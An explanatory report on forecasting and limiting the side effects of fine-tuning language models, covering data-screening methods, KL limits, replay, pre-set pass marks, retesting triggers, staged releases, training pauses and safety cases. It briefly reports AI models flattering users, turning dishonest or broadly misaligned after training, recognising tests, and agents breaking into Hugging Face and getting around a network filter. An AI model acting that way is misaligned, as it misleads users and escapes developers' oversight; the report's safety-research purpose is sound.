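Here α sets the strength. If the model now names pandas as its favourite animal more often, the prediction is that fine-tuning on the dataset will have the same effect.

The test used data that another model had written under instructions to love something, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan. Filters had removed anything that revealed the preference, leaving number sequences or ordinary short answers. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected the preferences. The table shows the share of Qwen3-14B's responses that mentioned the preferred thing.

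| Planted preference | Before training | Predicted | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were close. The third had the right direction but missed most of the effect. The fourth was for a rise, but training nearly eliminated the preference. For pandas in the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted 23.2% and the measured rate was 63.4%. A developer who read these predictions as rates would have badly underestimated two of the strongest effects.

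The predictions also depend on α. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which they describe elsewhere as the one from the highest α at which the model still wrote coherently. That limit is not tied to the amount of training a developer plans, so there is little reason to expect the predicted size to be right.

The method ranked the datasets incorrectly on safety. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of a set of attack prompts. Wang, Xu and colleagues predicted higher rates after training on two sets of harmless instructions (47.3% and 52.1%) than after training on secure or insecure code (45.1% and 44.9%). The measured rates were higher after the code (47.9% and 45.4%) than after the instructions (41.9% and 44.9%).

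The method took about 7.5 minutes of processor time on Qwen3-14B, compared with 28 to 42 minutes for fine-tuning. For datasets this small, a developer could instead train a copy of the model and test it. The time saved would matter more for a long run, but nobody has shown that the method works at that scale or on a mixture in which only a few examples carry the preference.

### Measuring data against a trait

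Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025 as a way to monitor and control a model's character. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. An automated procedure uses this description to collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The persona vector is the model's average internal activity on the first group minus its average on the second, so it gives the direction in which activity shifts when the trait appears.

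To score a training example, the developer runs the model on it and projects its activity h onto the persona vector v:

projection = (h · v) / |v|

The dot product h · v is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |v| is the length of the vector v. A high projection means that the model's internal representation of the example resembles the trait.

A training response's projection is most informative when compared with the projection of the model's own answer to the same prompt. Suppose a dataset's responses have an average projection of 1.8 on a sycophancy vector, and the model's own responses average 1.7. Training on this data should change the model's sycophancy very little, even though the data is quite sycophantic. If the model's own responses averaged 0.5, training on the same data could make the model more sycophantic. This agrees with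 Ren and Sutherland's formula, in which the effect of an example depends on the gap between the model's current prediction and the training target.

A persona vector could identify data that makes a model more agreeable even if the data contains no obvious flattery. But projecting the bird names onto vectors for sycophancy, deception and malice would not reveal a 19th-century persona, because someone would first have to think of that persona and describe it to create a vector for it.

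### Which examples do the damage?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but some examples contribute much more than others. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the model's weights to identify these examples. They train one copy of the model on harmful responses and another on preferences for safe ones, then subtract the original weights from each copy's weights to get a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction.

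At each step of ordinary fine-tuning, they measured how far the weights had moved from their starting values along each of these directions, a quantity they call cumulative parameter drift. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of everyday instructions, the weights drifted steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Early on, the drift went from 0 to 6 while an automated safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

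A developer who tested safety during the first phase would have seen a small loss and might have continued. The drift was an earlier warning sign, but an imprecise one, because the relationship between drift and safety loss varies between models. Llama 3.1 8B lost safety more steadily on another dataset.

To score one example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues compute the update that a single training step on it would make. They scale the update to a standard length for each part of the network, because otherwise short responses tend to score too high, and then calculate

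risk = (movement towards danger) − (movement towards safety)

In a model with only two weights, the danger direction could be (1, 0) and the safety direction (0, 1). An example whose scaled update is (0.6, −0.8) would then have a risk of 0.6 − (−0.8) = 1.4. An example with a scaled update of (0.6, 0.8) moves the model just as far towards danger, but its risk is only 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 because it also moves the model towards safety. The real score adds up these differences over all the trained parts of the network.

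They then ranked the Dolly examples by risk, took five groups of 1,000 ranging from highest to lowest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each group. The table shows the attack success rate and compares their score with the score from a reward model trained to judge safety.

| Examples ranked by | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the update | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
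| Safety reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction, compared with one in six for the reward model. Scores from the 8-billion-parameter model also ranked the groups correctly for a 32-billion-parameter model, so a developer could do the scoring on a smaller model. The method still requires training the two extra copies, and it works best from a starting point where safety is already sensitive to small changes. From a less sensitive starting point, the attack success rate for the highest-risk group was only 38.4%.

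Scoring training examples by their effect makes more sense than checking whether each one is acceptable, because a reviewer could approve every example and the model could still get much worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on answers that were all appropriate in their own setting but taught a behaviour that was wrong in another. The share of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

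### Does someone have to name the behaviour first?

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the data instead of a list of behaviours. They use a sparse autoencoder to find features whose activity differs significantly between the better and worse responses in preference data, and show these features to the developer as things the model might learn. Using this approach, they found that training on Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, made a model easier to talk out of its safety rules than it had been after supervised fine-tuning.

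The developer can then correct for an unwanted feature before training, for example by subtracting a multiple of its score from the reward. If a flattering answer gets a reward of 0.8 and an honest one gets 0.7, a penalty of 0.2 for flattery lowers the flattering answer to 0.6, below the honest one. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tested such corrections by planting traits, including overconfidence, in 5% of a dataset's prompts. Most corrections substantially reduced the traits, but filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for traits spread across a whole response.

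The methods ask for different things in advance:

| Method | What the developer must supply besides the model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Open-ended reading by a language model | Nothing |
| Forecast from ratings and past results | A definition of each failure, sample questions, and results of earlier fine-tuning |
| Adding the dataset's average activity | Test questions for each behaviour |
| Persona vectors | A description of each trait |
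| Direction of weight updates | Harmful examples and safe preferences |
| Comparing better and worse responses | Preference pairs and a trained sparse autoencoder |

Only the first and last methods can reveal a behaviour that nobody has named, and someone still has to recognise it as a problem. Both describe what is in the data, but some side effects come from associations the model already has. In the behavioural couplings that Hahm and colleagues built, the fine-tuning examples mentioned owls but never trees, so neither reading them carefully nor comparing responses would have given anyone a reason to think of acacias.

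Adding a dataset's average activity to the model could bring out such an association, because the association comes from the model itself. A developer could run the whole evaluation suite this way instead of a few chosen questions. Wang, Xu and colleagues have not tried this, and the suite would still need a question about trees. The problem is smaller for familiar faults. Deception is already on Chen, Lee and colleagues' list, so a developer could have used their forecaster on the business-skills data behind Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty, although no one has published such a test.

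## What would a better stopping rule require?

Developers can use a forecaster that is right about 70% of the time to choose which tests to write, but not to decide when to stop training. A better stopping rule would also have to limit damage to behaviour that nobody tests. To do that, a developer could keep each round of training from changing the model more than necessary, set the conditions for release before training starts, repeat the full tests whenever enough change has built up, or give a new version to a few users first.

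### Changing the model less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets under supervised fine-tuning and under reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare ones that had learned the new task equally well. For the language model, they measured forgetting on six standard tests of other abilities, such as general knowledge and programming.

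Under reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks barely changed as the model improved at the new one. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar improvements only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training responses come from. Their reinforcement learning was on-policy, meaning the model learned from responses it had just generated. Training therefore mostly reweighted answers that were already fairly likely. Supervised examples can come from any source. The invented question below has two correct answers, and the supervised examples always use the less likely one.

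| Response | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Second correct answer | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.51 | 2.30 |

Both trained models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model.

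Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers, so they tested separately on the chemistry questions whether this explains why it causes less forgetting. An on-policy method that used only correct answers caused as little forgetting as ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that learned from another model's wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

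They then looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. In a small image classifier, the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for various measures of how far the weights had moved. (They swapped the two models in the formula; the usual order explained 93%.) In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. When they trained the classifier on supervised labels chosen to stay as close as possible to its original predictions, it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. How far the predictions move therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

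This is useful for unmeasured side effects because a developer can track the KL divergence on the training prompts without listing the old abilities that might suffer. But the experiments used small models, and Shenfeld and colleagues say the relationship is untested on the largest ones. They also measured forgetting, which is only one source of side effects. Reinforcement learning made GPT-4o flatter its users and taught ChatGPT to mention goblins because those habits earned higher rewards. Staying close to the starting model would have limited the growth of these habits but would not have corrected the rewards.

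### What a small KL divergence allows

Rare responses hardly affect KL divergence, however dangerous they are. If training raised the rate of dangerous instructions from one response in a million to one in a thousand and left the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged, the divergence would be only about 0.006. Yet in a billion responses, the number containing dangerous instructions would rise from about 1,000 to about 1 million.

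A limit on KL divergence also limits how much the rate of any behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of K can change the rate by at most √(K/2), which is 7 percentage points when K = 0.01. This rules out a jump from 20% to 40%, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a behaviour that should almost never happen.

The guarantee also holds only for the prompts in the calculation. If the model's answers change completely on one prompt in 10,000, with a divergence of 20 on that prompt, the average rises by only 0.002. If the developer's sample contains no such prompt, the average doesn't rise. Measuring the divergence on mathematics problems gives little information about what the model now tells a user in distress.

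### Protecting behaviour that someone has named

Continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones, offers more targeted protection. Alssum and colleagues used one of its methods, replay, to preserve nearly all of a model's refusals while it learned mathematics.

They also tried a method that costs less on some tasks. At each step, the program calculates the gradient g of the loss on the new task and the gradient s of the loss on stored safety examples. If the product g · s is negative, an update that helps with the task would make the model worse on the safety examples. The program then removes the conflicting part:

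g′ = g − [(g · s) / (s · s)] s

If a model has two weights, with g = (3, −1) and s = (0, 2), the dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The update changes the first weight by the same amount as the uncorrected gradient would, and doesn't change the second.

After training on Python code, this method gave an attack success rate of 0.4%, compared with 46.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and both scored the same on the main programming test. It worked less well on harmful data, with a rate of 16.6% when 10% of the mathematics data was harmful. Preserving the model's internal activity kept the rate to 2.7% on that mixture, but the rate rose to 55.6% when the harmful share was 20%. Replay was the most robust of the three methods, with a rate of 4.8% even when 30% of the data was harmful.

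Replay needs few examples. When a tenth of the data was harmful, cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. The larger drawback is that replay makes models refuse more harmless requests, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found.

Stored examples mainly protect the behaviour they show. If OpenAI had replayed thousands of refusals while training the GPT-4o update, it would have had little reason to expect this to preserve the model's willingness to disagree with users. Replay can strongly protect the behaviours that someone thought to store, and a KL limit covers every behaviour but protects rare ones weakly, so a developer has good reason to use both.

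### Setting the pass mark before the run

A developer who waits to see a decline before deciding whether it matters can usually find a reason to accept it. Medical researchers avoid this in some trials by stating beforehand how much worse a new treatment may be than the existing one. A developer can similarly state in advance how much worse a new version of a model may be than a fixed earlier version.

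Here is an invented example. A test has 4,000 prompts in which a user describes a poor plan, and version 1 approves of 4.0% of the plans. Before training version 2, the developer writes down that no later version may exceed version 1's rate by more than 1.5 points. The measured difference d is uncertain, so the developer requires the upper end of its confidence range to stay within the margin:

upper limit = d + 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

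Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of prompts. If the true difference equals the margin, a candidate passes by chance about 5% of the time. Suppose version 2 approves of 4.6% of the plans and version 3 approves of 5.2%.

| Comparison | Difference | Upper limit | Within 1.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 with version 1 | 0.6 | 1.35 | Yes |
| Version 3 with version 2 | 0.6 | 1.39 | Yes |
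| Version 3 with version 1 | 1.2 | 1.97 | No |

Version 3 passes only if the developer compares it with its predecessor, which is how small losses accumulate unnoticed.

The rule also gives developers a reason to run large tests, because too little data makes a candidate more likely to fail. With 500 prompts, version 2's upper limit would be 2.7 points, so it would fail. An ordinary significance test on the same 500 prompts would find no significant difference, which a developer could report as good news.

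The developer must not use the 4,000 sealed prompts to choose the checkpoint. Its written plan could say that the run ends after at most 2,000 steps, that the team keeps the checkpoint with the best score on other tests, and that the team then runs the sealed test once on that checkpoint. If the checkpoint fails, the team releases nothing and writes a new sealed test for the next attempt. It must not try the other checkpoints on the same prompts, because one could pass by chance. If ten checkpoints were all exactly at the margin and their errors were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed.

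Covering many behaviours requires much more grading. A candidate identical to version 1 would have a 96% chance of passing the test above. With 50 independent tests like it, the candidate would have only about a 15% chance of passing them all. Doubling each test to 8,000 prompts raises the chance of passing all 50 to about 97%, but the team then has to grade 400,000 responses for every candidate.

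A fixed reference can also preserve faults. If version 1 flatters its users, version 3 can flatter them just as much and stay within the margin, so serious faults also need an absolute limit. Some losses, however, are worth accepting. Anthropic left out training that had contributed to dishonesty, and Claude Opus 4.8 would have failed a margin on business performance against Opus 4.7. A developer can allow for such losses by naming the ones it expects before the run.

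Developers can also rewrite their own conditions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if its competitors continue. It argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but it means a written condition will hold only if the developer is willing to keep it under competition.

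Narrower conditions have worked better. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February 2026. By January 2027, it aimed to find ways around its own weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. The company compared its automated system's results with those from bounties it ran between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October. The comparison was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed it, although the company judged the result itself.

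### Testing again when enough has changed

Another approach is to require a developer to repeat its most thorough tests once a model has changed by a set amount. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically schedule evaluations during training and before and after deployment. Anthropic's earlier policies also set numerical triggers.

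Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic was to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval from three months to six. Effective compute rises fourfold when a model's performance improves as much as it would have with four times the training compute, whatever caused the improvement.

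Anthropic measured both triggers from the last model it had tested comprehensively, so small steps added up. Three successive gains of 1.5 times make a total gain of 3.4 times, which would not have required a new assessment, but a fourth would have required one by bringing the total to 5.1 times.

The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called the later rule weaker than the original, partly because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether it had reached a trigger. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that a model's risk could therefore change within a threefold increase, before a fourfold trigger applies.

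Compute is a poor measure of side effects at any threshold. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, though it took very little compute compared with pretraining. Anthropic measured fine-tuning in calendar time because, as it acknowledged, it had no better metric. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so six months could include two or three of them. The assessments were also designed to test what a determined attacker could do with a model, including with its safety training removed, and not to detect flattery.

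The timing rules in the version in force since July 2026 set no number for compute or fine-tuning. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it adds the analysis within 30 days of finding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These rules give Anthropic room for judgement, but outsiders can't easily check whether an update should have prompted an analysis.

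The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must update a model's safety report when they have reason to believe that their argument for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These rules concern large-scale "systemic" risks, so a change in tone or a broken file format would not trigger an update.

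OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, describes how the company's practices fit the code and a similar Californian law. The process it describes covers released models and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some that OpenAI uses internally. A checkpoint in the middle of a run may therefore fall outside the process.

To catch side effects, a developer could rerun its full test suite after adding a reward signal, a new kind of training environment or a large new source of data, or when the KL divergence from the last fully tested version passes a set limit. The thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update would have met the first of these conditions, but OpenAI would still have needed a sycophancy test in the suite.

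A plan in Anthropic's current policy comes closer to this. The company intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for problems, including training data or processes that conflict with the constitution it wrote for its models.

### Release as part of the test

Some faults appear only in real use, so a developer can treat the first weeks of release as the last stage of testing. The developer gives the new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and withdraws it if something goes wrong.

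Suppose a product gives a billion responses a day, a new version has a fault in one response in 100,000, and the developer needs three days to notice the fault and withdraw the version. If everyone receives the new version at once, users will see 30,000 faulty responses. If 1% of users receive it first, they will see 300. But a fault that occurs once in ten million responses would appear only about three times among that 1% in three days, and the developer would probably then release the version to everyone.

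The developer also has to decide beforehand what it will watch. For models whose misuse could cause catastrophic harm, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk remained acceptable, and to review that evidence regularly. If the company could not provide the required protections even temporarily, it would replace the model with a less capable one.

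The same approach would work for ordinary side effects, as long as the monitoring doesn't rely on the signal that training has just raised. GPT-4o's trial with users failed this way, by relying on their ratings. Detecting slow harms also takes longer trials, because a week of data can't show whether people are becoming dependent on a model over several months.

The faults found this way affect the users in the first group, who often don't know that they are in a test. Some may be in a crisis when they meet a version that encourages impulsive decisions. Asking for volunteers deals with the lack of consent, but volunteers are likely to be more experienced and sceptical than other users, so they may not run into the same faults. A staged release exposes fewer people than releasing the same version to everyone at once, but it becomes harmful when a developer uses it in place of tests that could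 have found the fault first.

Withdrawal also has limits. The developer has to keep the old version running, and some customers may already have rebuilt their software around the new one. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

A developer's own staff and AI agents are often the first users of a new model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, published on 30 November 2026, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. The delay gives the company some time to find a fault before the model can affect its successor.

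### Runs halted for safety

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed training for reasons other than a model being finished. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use of them that involved tools. Anthropic also paused some riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

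Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a further delay at the end of November. According to Scripps News, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its weights from theft. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no specific safety risk had prompted the delay.

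In OpenAI's two cases, the problem was containment, and the company said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. A stronger barrier around the training environment would meet that condition even if the reward and data stayed the same, so the model could go on learning whatever it had been learning before. The pauses therefore provide no evidence about when a model's behaviour is good enough, but they do show that a leading developer can interrupt training despite the expense. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and Amodei acknowledged that the setback had been costly.

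### Making the case for more training

Developers could also make stopping the default and continue training only if they can explain why continuing is safe. That explanation could take the form of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which it defines to include training and fine-tuning.

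Before a new stretch of reinforcement learning, a developer could be required to show what the latest checkpoint does, what side effects the developer expects from the new data and rewards, how it will contain the model, and which result would end the run. Listing the expected side effects would at least make the developer look for them. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says that developers of AI able to automate research should make a strong case that training has not given their models dangerous goals, whether on purpose or by accident, or that the models won't cause a catastrophe on their own for some other reason. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally.

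Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of the structure of a safety case. It claims that severe misalignment present across situations but unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It says that two of these arguments show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

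Several moderate arguments can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the chance of a hidden fault starts at 20%, and each of three arguments cuts the odds to a third. The chance then falls to about 0.9%. If all three depend on tests with the same blind spot, they count as only one argument, and the chance is still about 8%. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

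Someone also has to decide whether the case is good enough. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if Anthropic's oversight trust requests it, or if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the published version omits important information. In his November essay, Amodei calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or independent organisations, and for risk assessments that cover the models companies use internally.
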